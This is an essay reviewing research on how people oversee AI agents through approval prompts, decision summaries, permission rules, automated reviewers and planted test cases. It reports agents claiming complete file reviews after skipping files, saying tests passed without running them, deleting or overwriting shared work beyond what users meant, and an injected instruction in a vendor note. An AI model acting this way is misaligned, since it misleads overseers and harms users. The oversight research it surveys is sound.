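Adding the user's instruction and the relevant history to a payload probably helps reviewers catch harmful actions. The approval-screen experiment added both at once, so we can't tell how much either would help alone. The evidence for stating uncertainty is mostly that people liked it. Participants in the Microsoft studies praised the list of assumptions, and one valued the specification for showing what the agent had failed to find, but the version in the controlled study didn't help people catch more errors. Nobody has tested whether offering alternatives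 leads people to approve fewer harmful actions, though four participants in the first Microsoft study wanted to suggest another option instead of only accepting or rejecting the agent's request.

There is some indirect evidence that organising a long record helps. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on finding important decisions that an agent had made without telling the user. In one set of tasks, the researchers had changed how a program behaved in ways that its existing tests didn't detect. The models usually found more of these decisions, and more of the evidence for them, when software had first grouped related events and linked them to their sources. This may not apply to people, who can lose interest as they read.

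*Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes a study that would come closer to the missing comparison between summaries and raw payloads. Reviewers would see an agent's code changes alone, with the raw trace, or with evidence extracted from the trace. The study would mainly measure how often they approve incorrect changes, and would also check whether their confidence matches their accuracy.

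An experiment on approval prompts would need to add the goal, the uncertainty and the alternatives one at a time, make harmful proposals rare, and include some false summaries. If each person saw only one harmful proposal, and a new screen lowered unsafe approvals from 32.5% to 24.2%, researchers would need about 900 people (450 per screen) for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is fewer than the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study.

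## What should a summary say about goal, uncertainty and alternatives, and who should write it?

Researchers have tested most parts of a decision summary separately, often using other tasks, such as cockpit work or answering medical questions. Their results suggest that a summary should quote the user, name the facts nobody has checked, and keep the agent's own account away from the centre of the screen.

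### The goal in the user's own words

An agent can describe its goal truthfully and still mislead the reviewer. In one example from Anthropic's log of agents' mistakes, a user asked for help to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. "Goal: clean up old branches" would have been true whichever copies the agent tried to delete. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A reviewer who saw only the goal would have known what the agent was trying to do, but not whether it had found the right job.

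The reviewer needs the goal to judge the action against, so the goal should come from the user. Two tests with automated reviewers support this. When Hossain and colleagues stopped their monitoring software from comparing actions with the user's restrictions, it caught 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. Anthropic tried a version of its automated reviewer that saw only the tool calls, not the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

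A vague instruction is still vague when a summary quotes it. In one kind of miss that Anthropic describes, the automated reviewer took the user's instruction to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The person who wrote those words has an advantage over any model because they know what they meant, but a colleague reviewing the action would have to ask them.

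The software also has to select which words to quote. In a long conversation, leaving out "summary totals only" would be as harmful as paraphrasing it badly. Hossain and colleagues' design avoids this problem by having the user state the restrictions along with the task.

### Does a confidence score help?

A confidence score can help people if it rises and falls with the system's accuracy. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with a computer that helped them handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the computer was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change as conditions changed. Those who saw the changing score had fewer stalls, were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working, and estimated the computer's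 accuracy more precisely.

AI agents' confidence scores are much less informative. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks they completed only 22% of the time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence with all three methods it tested, and suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. The scores were still useful for ranking, since actions with low scores were more likely to fail. But a reviewer who sees "77% confident" will probably read it as a probability.

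A second model doesn't necessarily do better. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising model read an agent's data analysis and estimated how often slightly different choices would have led to a more positive conclusion. Its estimates correlated with the actual frequency at 0.34 when the data contained a real pattern and at 0.18 when there was none. Telling the model to look for bugs may help, since that gave Kaddour and colleagues their best-calibrated scores.

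People may not benefit from the uncertainty scores that language models currently produce. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw either a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or uncertain words highlighted in red.

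| Display | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy significantly. Highlighting words made people agree with the model more often, perhaps because the words without highlighting looked safe. People who saw a score for each step searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for those who saw no uncertainty display, and they clicked fewer of the links provided. They did about as well with less checking, so the searches they skipped may not have mattered much on these questions. At an approval prompt, though, the most important fact is often in a file, and a reviewer who studies the agent's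 scores instead of opening the file could miss the problem.

### From "I'm not sure" to "not known"

The way an answer expresses uncertainty can greatly change how much people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% with "I am certain it's". According to Villavicencio and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is uncertainty, but..." did.

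These phrases help only if they match how likely the model is to be right. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) summarises earlier research in which models answering in English were less accurate when they expressed certainty. A reviewer who trusted an agent's confident wording could therefore check the wrong proposals.

An explicit "not known" entry avoids much of this problem because it names a fact the reviewer can look up. From "Not known: whether report.csv contains individual rows", the reviewer learns which file to open and what to look for, which they couldn't learn from "I'm fairly sure this is fine".

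Software can produce these entries without relying on the agent's assessment of its own work. Hossain and colleagues' monitor reports "unknown" when its record is too incomplete to judge an action, instead of treating missing evidence as a sign of safety. It did so in 6 of 120 cases with a violation and 2 of 120 without one. Reviewers are more likely to keep paying attention to an entry this rare than to a warning that appears on every prompt.

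### Showing more than one option

A recommendation can stop people from considering other options. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute a flight in four simulated cases. Ten pilots sketched routes themselves, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask it for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer suggested a route as soon as it found a problem with the original one.

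In one case the computer's suggestion was poor because it treated the weather forecast as certain. The researchers wanted to see whether an automatic suggestion would make pilots forget what they knew about how unreliable forecasts can be. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in their NASA report on the study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, that one of the three designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. With ten pilots per design, that could mean four pilots instead of one, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

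Comparing options can also reveal what the computer has not accounted for. One pilot who had to sketch the routes drew one north of a storm and another south of it. While drawing the southern route, the pilot realised the storm might move further south than forecast, and adjusted the route to allow for that.

Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) turns this idea into a general proposal called evaluative AI. The person chooses an option to consider, and the system provides evidence for and against it, without necessarily making a recommendation.

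Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of this with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The model's prediction was wrong for half the houses. Some participants saw the prediction and the evidence for it, while others saw no prediction, only the evidence for each of the three prices.

| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for all three prices |
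|---|---|---|
| Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 53.3% |
| Gave a different answer when it was right | 17.8% | 24.4% |
| Average total time | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw evidence for every price repeated fewer of the model's mistakes, but they also departed more often from its correct answers. If reviewers approved harmful actions and refused harmless ones at those rates, showing all the options would reduce total mistakes only if more than about 24% of an agent's actions were harmful. If 1% were harmful, it would be worthwhile only if approving a harmful action was more than about 32 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That ratio is plausible for leaked invoices, but not for most edits to a project's files.

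People didn't take significantly longer to use the extra evidence, but each house had only six features. Alternatives add lines to an approval prompt. At 100 proposals an hour, a reviewer using the consequence statement has less than three seconds to spare per proposal, so even a short list of alternatives could create a growing backlog.

The quality of the options also matters. For one house, the evidence favoured a medium price although the correct answer was high, and everyone chose medium. An agent could create the same problem by listing only alternatives that make its own choice look best. A useful alternative, such as a new file that contains only totals, achieves the user's goal with less risk.

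### Whether the action can be undone, and what it affects

A reviewer can't learn from an agent's reasons for an action how much damage a mistake would do. Anthropic describes agents that misjudge an action's "blast radius", the range of things it affects. For example, an agent may delete something that other people are using because it believes the thing is only for testing. If asked for its reasons, it would give that mistaken belief.

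How readily a reviewer should refuse an action depends on the stakes. Even a reviewer who fully understands the agent's purpose can't tell how cautious to be without knowing whether the action is reversible.

A warning that an action can't be undone would also appear rarely. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. Of the 355,942 actions in them, 0.3% matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The true share may be higher because a list of patterns can't cover every irreversible action.

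Scope is most useful when given as a number or a name, such as three databases, one recipient outside the company, or every branch on the shared server. Software can often take these details from the command and the system it affects. The reasons for showing them come from past accidents and decision theory, because none of the experiments here tested whether they help reviewers refuse harmful actions more often.

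### When do explanations reduce overreliance?

Explanations often make people accept an AI system's answer whether or not it is right. Le and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021) among the evidence for this. The title of a 2023 paper by Vasconcelos and colleagues, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, seems to contradict it. Hossain and colleagues reconcile the two by arguing that explanations can increase overreliance unless they make the answer easier to verify.

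A simple calculation shows why this cost matters. Checking a proposal is worthwhile if

time to check < chance of harm × chance that the check reveals it × time the harm would cost

Suppose 1 in 100 proposals is harmful and a check always reveals the harm. If the reviewer needs three minutes to work through a trace, checking is worthwhile only if the harm would mean more than five hours of lost work. If they can open report.csv and see the rows in ten seconds, the threshold drops to about 17 minutes of lost work.

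An explanation such as "I have prepared the totals the auditor needs" makes harm seem less likely, so the reviewer has less reason to check, and it doesn't make checking quicker. A link to the file makes checking quicker without offering assurance about the contents. In research that *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises, explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources they could verify reduced their reliance on incorrect ones.

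Links to evidence help only if people follow them. In the design study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some participants accepted a wrong answer because they could see evidence beside it. Others didn't open every screenshot when several supported the same claim. A summary should therefore link first to the evidence that would settle the question, which for the invoice email is the attachment.

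### How accurately do agents describe their own work?

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as checking a billing program for security faults. They planted defects in the files and compared each agent's final report with the record of what it had read. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

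| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files without mentioning it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

When agents skipped files, their reports were misleading 80% of the time. Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. More capable models within the Claude and GPT families were no more honest about the files they had skipped. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so the rates may be lower in everyday work.

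Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found related problems in real coding sessions. The agents mentioned only 9.4% of their actions in their final reports, which is understandable when a typical session has 59 actions and a typical report contains four claims. More worryingly, the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. In one report, the agent claimed "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files and never run them.

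Users notice such errors too. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 679 reports (10.3%) involved an agent misrepresenting what it had done.

These studies concern reports on finished work. An approval prompt is easier to check in one respect, because software can display the pending command beside the agent's description. But the reviewer of the invoice email also needs to know where report.csv came from, which depends on work the agent has already done.

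An agent can give a false description without meaning to. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for reports that look successful, though they didn't test this. A false description affects a reviewer the same way whether the agent is mistaken or trying to persuade.

Because of this risk, Anthropic hides the agent's prose from its automated reviewer, which sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Otherwise the agent could argue, for example, that an action is safe because the user "implicitly approved it earlier". In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse on cases of overreach when it could also read the agent's messages and the tools' results. Anthropic added both at once, so the test doesn't show how much of the decline came from the agent's prose. A drawback of hiding both is that the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number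 or made it up.

A person may need an explanation more than a model does, especially if they can't read the command. Showing the agent's explanation separately, labeled as the agent's, would still give them one without presenting it as established fact.

### Writing the summary from recorded events

Software can write much of a summary from its record of the agent's actions. Hossain and colleagues' monitor adds about 24 milliseconds per check and doesn't call a language model. In a test, it detected 107 of 120 violations, reported "unknown" for six and missed seven. It also raised five false alarms in 120 harmless cases. The test reused 24 basic scenarios, so real violations may be more varied and harder to detect.

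The record has to be complete. When the researchers removed part of it, the monitor detected only 64% of cumulative violations, down from 86%. A reviewer who had learned to trust the consequence statement would then see a harmless-looking sentence above a harmful action.

A second language model could instead turn the record into readable sentences. This would remove the agent's influence but not the risk of error. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to list the steps that agents said they would take, and 33 of the 171 steps they checked weren't in the original text. A model also judged whether the record supported 99 claims from agents' reports, and it accepted 66, while a person accepted only 36. If a model writes any part of a summary, each sentence should link to the event behind it.

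A summary is probably most reliable when its parts come from different sources. The goal should come from the user, the action from the pending call, and the action's history from the record. The agent or another model can suggest alternatives, because the reviewer can judge a suggestion without having to trust the model's account of what has already happened. Whoever writes the summary, the software must run exactly the action the reviewer approved.

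### A summary for the invoice email

| Line | What the reviewer reads | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user wrote: "summary totals only" | The user's message |
| Action | Email report.csv to the external auditor. | The pending tool call |
| Effect | The auditor would receive a file built from raw invoice rows. | The event record |
| Not known | Whether the file contains individual rows. No recorded step adds them up. | A gap in the event record |
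| Reach | One person outside the company. Cannot be undone after sending. | The address and a fixed rule for email |
| Options | Open report.csv. Ask for a new file with totals only. Refuse. Approve. | The software, with a suggestion from a model |

The instruction comes first because the reviewer has to compare everything else with it. The instruction also lets a colleague who has never seen the task judge the request.

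The action line copies the pending call, so it doesn't depend on the agent's description. The effect line adds the history, and clicking it should open the steps where the agent selected the rows and wrote the file.

The "not known" line distinguishes this email from a legitimate one. An email with a file of totals would have the same effect line, but its record would include a step that added up the rows, and the summary could link to that step instead of reporting a gap. If the software can inspect the file and count its rows, it should show the result so the reviewer doesn't have to guess.

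The reviewer can use the reach line to decide how cautious to be. Since nobody can take back the email, even a modest suspicion is reason enough to open the attachment.

Opening the file is the first option because it takes seconds and would settle the question. The request for a new file makes it easier for the reviewer to say no, since they don't have to write an explanation and the auditor still gets the totals.

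The summary leaves out the agent's reasons and its confidence. The agent produced both after reading the vendor's note, so the attacker who planted instructions in it could have influenced them. A reviewer who wants them can open a separate panel labelled "Agent's explanation", preferably after looking at the file.

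## Which actions should reach a person, and in what form?

A decision summary takes time to read, so a company can ask people to read one for only some of an agent's actions. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, 2026) concludes that involving people as much as possible isn't enough for effective oversight, which also has to bring out the moments that matter early enough for a person to step in. Designers have tried to find those moments by calculating when to check, ranking actions by severity, letting users write rules, and having a second model do most of the reviewing.

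### How often should an agent stop for a check?

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use agents that worked from start to finish before anyone checked the result. Seven were unhappy with this, but checking every step didn't appeal either. One participant said that in that case, "I'd rather do it myself".

When the final result looked wrong, participants usually went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Zhou and colleagues turned this routine into a model that places checks where they save the user the most time:

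1. Each step has some chance of being correct. Once a step goes wrong, the model treats everything after it as wrong too.
2. At a check, the user looks at the current result. If it is right, the agent carries on, and nobody has to look at the earlier steps again.
3. If the result is wrong, the user inspects each step since the last check until the first mistake turns up, and the agent redoes the work from there.
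4. The computer works backwards from the end of the task, comparing the expected time for every possible next check and keeping the shortest.

Suppose the user has just confirmed step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. For each step *m* between them, the model works out what a first mistake there would cost:

cost of a mistake at *m* = time to inspect steps *i* + 1 to *m* + time to redo steps *m* to *j* + expected time from step *m* − 1 onwards

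expected time = time to check + chance of no mistake × expected time from *j* onwards + sum over *m* of (chance that the first mistake is at *m* × its cost)

The formula leaves out the time spent explaining the mistake to the agent, because the user has to do that whenever the check happens.

For example, take a task with four steps, and assume that a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting one step takes five, and redoing one takes 20. The formula gives these expected times, not counting the agent's first run:

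| When the user checks | Each step is 87.5% reliable | Each step is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 60 s | 41 s |
| After the second step and at the end | 47 s | 22 s |
| Only at the end | 51 s | 13 s |

A halfway check saves time with the less reliable agent because it catches mistakes before the agent builds on them, but with the more reliable agent it mostly interrupts good work.

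Zhou and colleagues tested their model with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks placed by the model, compared with 265 seconds with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the model's checks. Each check was also 38% quicker, because people had only the latest steps to consider. The extra checks saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% longer when it came late.

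The study's conditions favoured frequent checks. Six of every seven tasks contained a mistake, and the researchers set the reliability of each step between 87.5% and 93%, at which an agent completes about a third of tasks without error. Participants didn't try any other schedule, so a check placed halfway without any calculation might have helped as much.

The model has two larger weaknesses as a way to prevent harm. It counts only time, so it would give little reason to check the invoice email before the agent sends it, since sending a corrected one takes seconds. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding factors other than time and requiring a check before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent is. The model also assumes that a person who checks always recognises a mistake. In the first study, participants failed to identify the error in 5 of 40 runs, and reviewers at approval prompts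 have done much worse.

### Ranking alerts by severity

Hospitals have long had to choose when to interrupt experts, because their prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug interactions. InformationWeek's *Medication Alert Fatigue Is Curable* describes a typical system with three tiers. For the most serious interactions, a "hard stop" requires the doctor to cancel the order or discontinue one of the drugs. In the next tier, the doctor can override the alert but has to give a reason.

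Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, examined past alerts to see whether ranking them by severity made a difference. Clinicians accepted the most severe alerts 100% of the time where the software ranked them and 34% of the time where it didn't, according to the summary in *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*. Hard stops help explain the 100% rate, because a doctor can't ignore an alert that blocks the order. The result is therefore weak evidence that ranking makes people judge alerts better.

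People also stop heeding a "severe" label if it is usually wrong. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts between 2019 and 2021. One combination of blood thinners caused almost half of the alerts. Many were false alarms, partly because the software did not account for facts about the individual patient. Pharmacists who reviewed the overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, which suggests that most overrides were reasonable.

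Experts don't agree on how many severity levels to use or what to call them, according to *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*. One panellist suggested rating a drug interaction as more severe when an easy alternative exists, since there is less reason to accept the risk. That idea would suit agents' actions too. The email with report.csv would rank highly because the agent could easily make a file with only the totals, while an equally risky action with no substitute would rank lower.

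### Rules that users write in advance

A user could decide once what an agent may do, instead of answering the same question repeatedly. Ting Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experiment from August 2026 with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and some follow-up work. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

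One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and sent participants the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Model screens first | Standing rules |
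|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjusting for the order and type of action, Yan estimates that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% interval: 8.1 to 32.1). Standing rules also blocked 14.5 points less than screening by a model, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

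The rules failed mainly because most of them sent the decision back to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the 245 overreaching actions in this group came back to them as prompts, and they approved 133. Of the other 46, the rules blocked 31 and allowed 15.

Some of the people most opposed to an action would have chosen "never", so the prompts went to people who were more willing to approve. This selection effect can't explain the whole difference in approval rates. Even if participants would have refused all 46 actions that their rules decided, they would have approved 54% overall, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already taken care of safety. Yan's data aren't enough to test this, but participants in all three groups felt similarly in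 control even though they blocked very different amounts of overreach.

Some of the approvals may also have been sensible, because Yan counted any action the task didn't call for as overreach, even if the user would have welcomed it. In the rules group, everyone who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and many users would be glad of that call. Letting the agent read private messages is harder to defend, but 17 of the 23 people whose rules led to that prompt allowed it.

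Private information was also the only one of the four categories in which "never" would not have blocked any necessary actions. Just 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for it. They couldn't have known what requests would come, so "ask" probably looked like the cautious choice.

The study put nobody's money or messages at risk and took about 11 minutes. Yan also added people to the rules group after the random assignment ended, but the difference was larger, at 25 points, among the 94 people from the original sample.

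The screening model's results also cast doubt on the idea that people miss harm mainly because it is rare. Seven of the model's ten prompts were about overreach, compared with seven of 18 for people who approved everything. If rarity were the main reason, the screened group should have refused more. They refused slightly less, though ten prompts may be too few for people to notice how many should be refused.

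### Permission that covers only similar actions

It is hard to choose a firm rule for a broad category such as sending email, because someone may want an agent to email the auditor but not the press. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals for user permissions and found three recurring aims: asking little of the user, defining rules precisely, and enforcing them predictably. None of the proposals fully achieved all three.

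Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, try to combine these aims in a system called ConLeash. It sits between the agent and its tools and describes each tool call by what it reads, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effect it has. When an agent asks to search for prices, for example, the user can allow searches throughout the sales folder. Later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of the user's whole home folder triggers a new prompt.

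The user can also set limits that no later approval overrides, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. ConLeash tracks sensitive data as the agent copies or transforms it, so this limit still applies after the agent compresses a file.

In a 16-person study, participants gave lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered everything a tool could do. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls through without a prompt because an earlier permission covered them. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

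These people were much more willing to commit than Yan's participants, possibly because they saw a specific request and could limit their answer to similar ones. But Li and colleagues didn't measure how often people refused a harmful request that went beyond an earlier permission. ConLeash gives the user another chance to refuse, but Yan's participants often didn't refuse when they had the chance.

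Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. In 291 of 1,435 tool calls, the agent went beyond what the user had already allowed. ConLeash flagged 278 of these, or between five and six prompts per session, which seems bearable. Claude Code's automatic mode stopped six. It screens for actions that are dangerous in themselves, and most of the 291 were ordinary operations in an unexpected place, such as deleting a folder that belonged to a different project. Many of the 291 may have been harmless, so automatic mode did not necessarily let through 285 harmful actions.

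ConLeash uses a language model to interpret each call, which takes 4.7 seconds unless the system has prepared the result in advance. A wrong interpretation can make it skip a needed prompt or show an unnecessary one. Three of the 48 limits that participants wrote were too vague for it to enforce, such as "don't touch my photos".

### Leaving most decisions to a second model

An automated reviewer can do most of the reviewing and leave a few decisions to people. According to Anthropic, the agent in Claude Code's automatic mode can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files in the project folder without a check, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits. Most other actions, including typed commands and web requests, go to the automated reviewer.

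The reviewer works in two stages. A quick filter, tuned to err toward flagging, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases of agent overreach. A slower check then re-examines whatever the filter flags. Adding this check reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overreach missed to 17%.

An obvious way to involve people would be to send them the actions on which the two stages disagree. The table applies Anthropic's rates to 1,000 actions, assuming that 10 are harmful:

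| Result of the two stages | Harmless actions | Harmful actions | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter lets it through | 906 | 0.7 | 0.1% |
| Filter flags it, slower check clears it | 80 | 1.0 | 1.3% |
| Both object | 4 | 8.3 | 68% |

A person who reviewed the disagreements would see 81 actions instead of 1,000, but only about one of them would be harmful. Harm would be almost as rare as before, so the reviewer would have nearly as much reason to stop looking. The rates for harmful actions come from 52 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain.

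Asking a person to review the actions that both stages reject would give them far more harmful actions to catch, but it would also let them undo correct blocks. If they approved 46% of the harmful actions, as Yan's participants did after a model had screened the actions, nearly four of the eight would go ahead. A block should therefore usually stand unless the user has a specific reason to lift it.

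It works better to choose actions for review based on their stakes than on doubt alone. Anthropic has estimated that 0.8% of agents' tool calls are irreversible, or eight in 1,000. Spending five minutes on each of those eight would take a person 40 minutes, while spending half a minute on each of the 1,000 would take more than eight hours. The software would need to recognise irreversible actions, but a simple rule is enough for some, such as emails to another company.

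People can also supply information the automated reviewer lacks about what they authorised. In Anthropic's test, the reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did (89% against 13.6%), but most of its misses on real overreach were errors about what the user had authorised. Instead of "Allow this command?", the prompt could read, "You said 'clean up the PR'. Did you mean to overwrite the project's shared history?" Users can answer that without decoding a command, because they know what they wanted.

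### When should the automated reviewer hand over?

When the automated reviewer blocks an action, Claude Code's agent normally looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

Three blocks in a row are a strong sign of trouble. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, three in a row would be blocked about once in 16 million sequences. In practice, an agent may try variations of the same harmless action, so false alarms will be more common. Reaching the limit of 20 blocks is weaker evidence in a very long session, because 5,000 harmless actions would produce about 20 needless blocks at that rate.

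One objection to this arrangement is that people who rarely review will do it badly. The clearest evidence on skill comes from airport officers who search X-ray images of luggage for weapons. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies in which screeners needed regular training to keep finding threats, and international regulations require such training. Reading an agent's commands is a different skill, so this evidence supports the objection only indirectly.

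Losing track of the task may be a bigger problem. Someone who takes over after 20 blocks has to work out what the agent was doing, what it has already changed and why the reviewer objected. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study checked faster when they had confirmed the earlier steps, an advantage that a person who has seen nothing for an hour lacks.

A company can reduce both problems by giving people some routine cases to review for practice. The software could also prepare a short summary of the session before the handover. Both measures take time, but much less than reviewing every action.

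### Making approval harder on purpose

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing" features, which make people think before they accept an AI system's answer, for instance by asking for their own answer first. These features reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than explanations did.

The researchers also found that people tended to do better with designs they liked and trusted less. Cognitive forcing most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. A company that chooses the approval screen its reviewers like best might therefore reject the most effective one, and even that screen might do little for the reviewers who need it most.

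Making people wait may not be enough. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in which people continued to miss rare targets even when they had to wait before answering or were shown which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. An "Approve" button that stays greyed out for five seconds could have the same weakness, since a reviewer can spend that time looking at the button instead of the action.

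Typed confirmations require more than waiting. A user who has to type the name of a database before deleting it can't approve by reflex, and may notice that it is the wrong database. But typing "report.csv" wouldn't show the reviewer what the file contains. A better confirmation for the invoice email would be the question "Does this file contain individual invoice rows?", because the reviewer would have to open the file to answer honestly. After enough repetitions, people may start typing names or answering such questions automatically.

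Varying how a warning looks slowed habituation in the experiment with phone apps, and it requires nothing from the user. But it also makes the screen less predictable. If the recipient or the restriction changes position, a hurried reviewer may not find it, so it is safer to vary the colour or border and keep the evidence in the same place.

Claude Code's automated reviewer never approves certain actions that it treats as the most dangerous, such as sending secrets to an outside service. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. That takes enough effort to rule out an accidental "yes", but the user can still go ahead for a good reason.

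A trial with nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals shows that friction can be too strong. When clinicians prescribed the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic, a combination that can cause serious bleeding, some got a near-hard stop and, as HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* explains, couldn't continue without calling the pharmacy. The others saw an ordinary warning that they could dismiss.

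The stop worked as its designers intended. After 57.2% of the stops, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the ordinary warnings. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients who needed one of the drugs had received it late, according to Penn Medicine.

The stop appeared 194 times, so it prevented about 85 more orders than ordinary warnings would have, with roughly one treatment delayed for every 21 additional orders prevented. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how many of those orders would have caused bleeding. A hard stop on an agent's action makes most sense when a delay does little harm, and even then someone who can lift it should be easy to reach.

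### Keeping reviewers alert with planted cases

Seeded tests can improve a reviewer's performance as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search images for a letter T among similar shapes. One image in ten contained a T. In part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 images to 250 ordinary ones and told students after each added image whether it contained a T and, if so, where. Some students saw the added images in one block, where half contained a T. Others saw them scattered among the ordinary images, and every added image contained a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary images than they did without the added images.

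In another experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. When every planted image contained the same letter, students improved only at finding that letter. A company that plants only dangerous deletions may therefore not help its reviewers catch leaks. Planted cases needn't be exact copies of real ones, though, since in earlier research planted guns and knives helped people find different guns and knives.

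Becker and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 students to find out why planting helps. Planting raised the share of targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%. Students looked sooner at shapes resembling the letter that most of the planted images contained, but they didn't look at more of each image. A final experiment suggested that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit.

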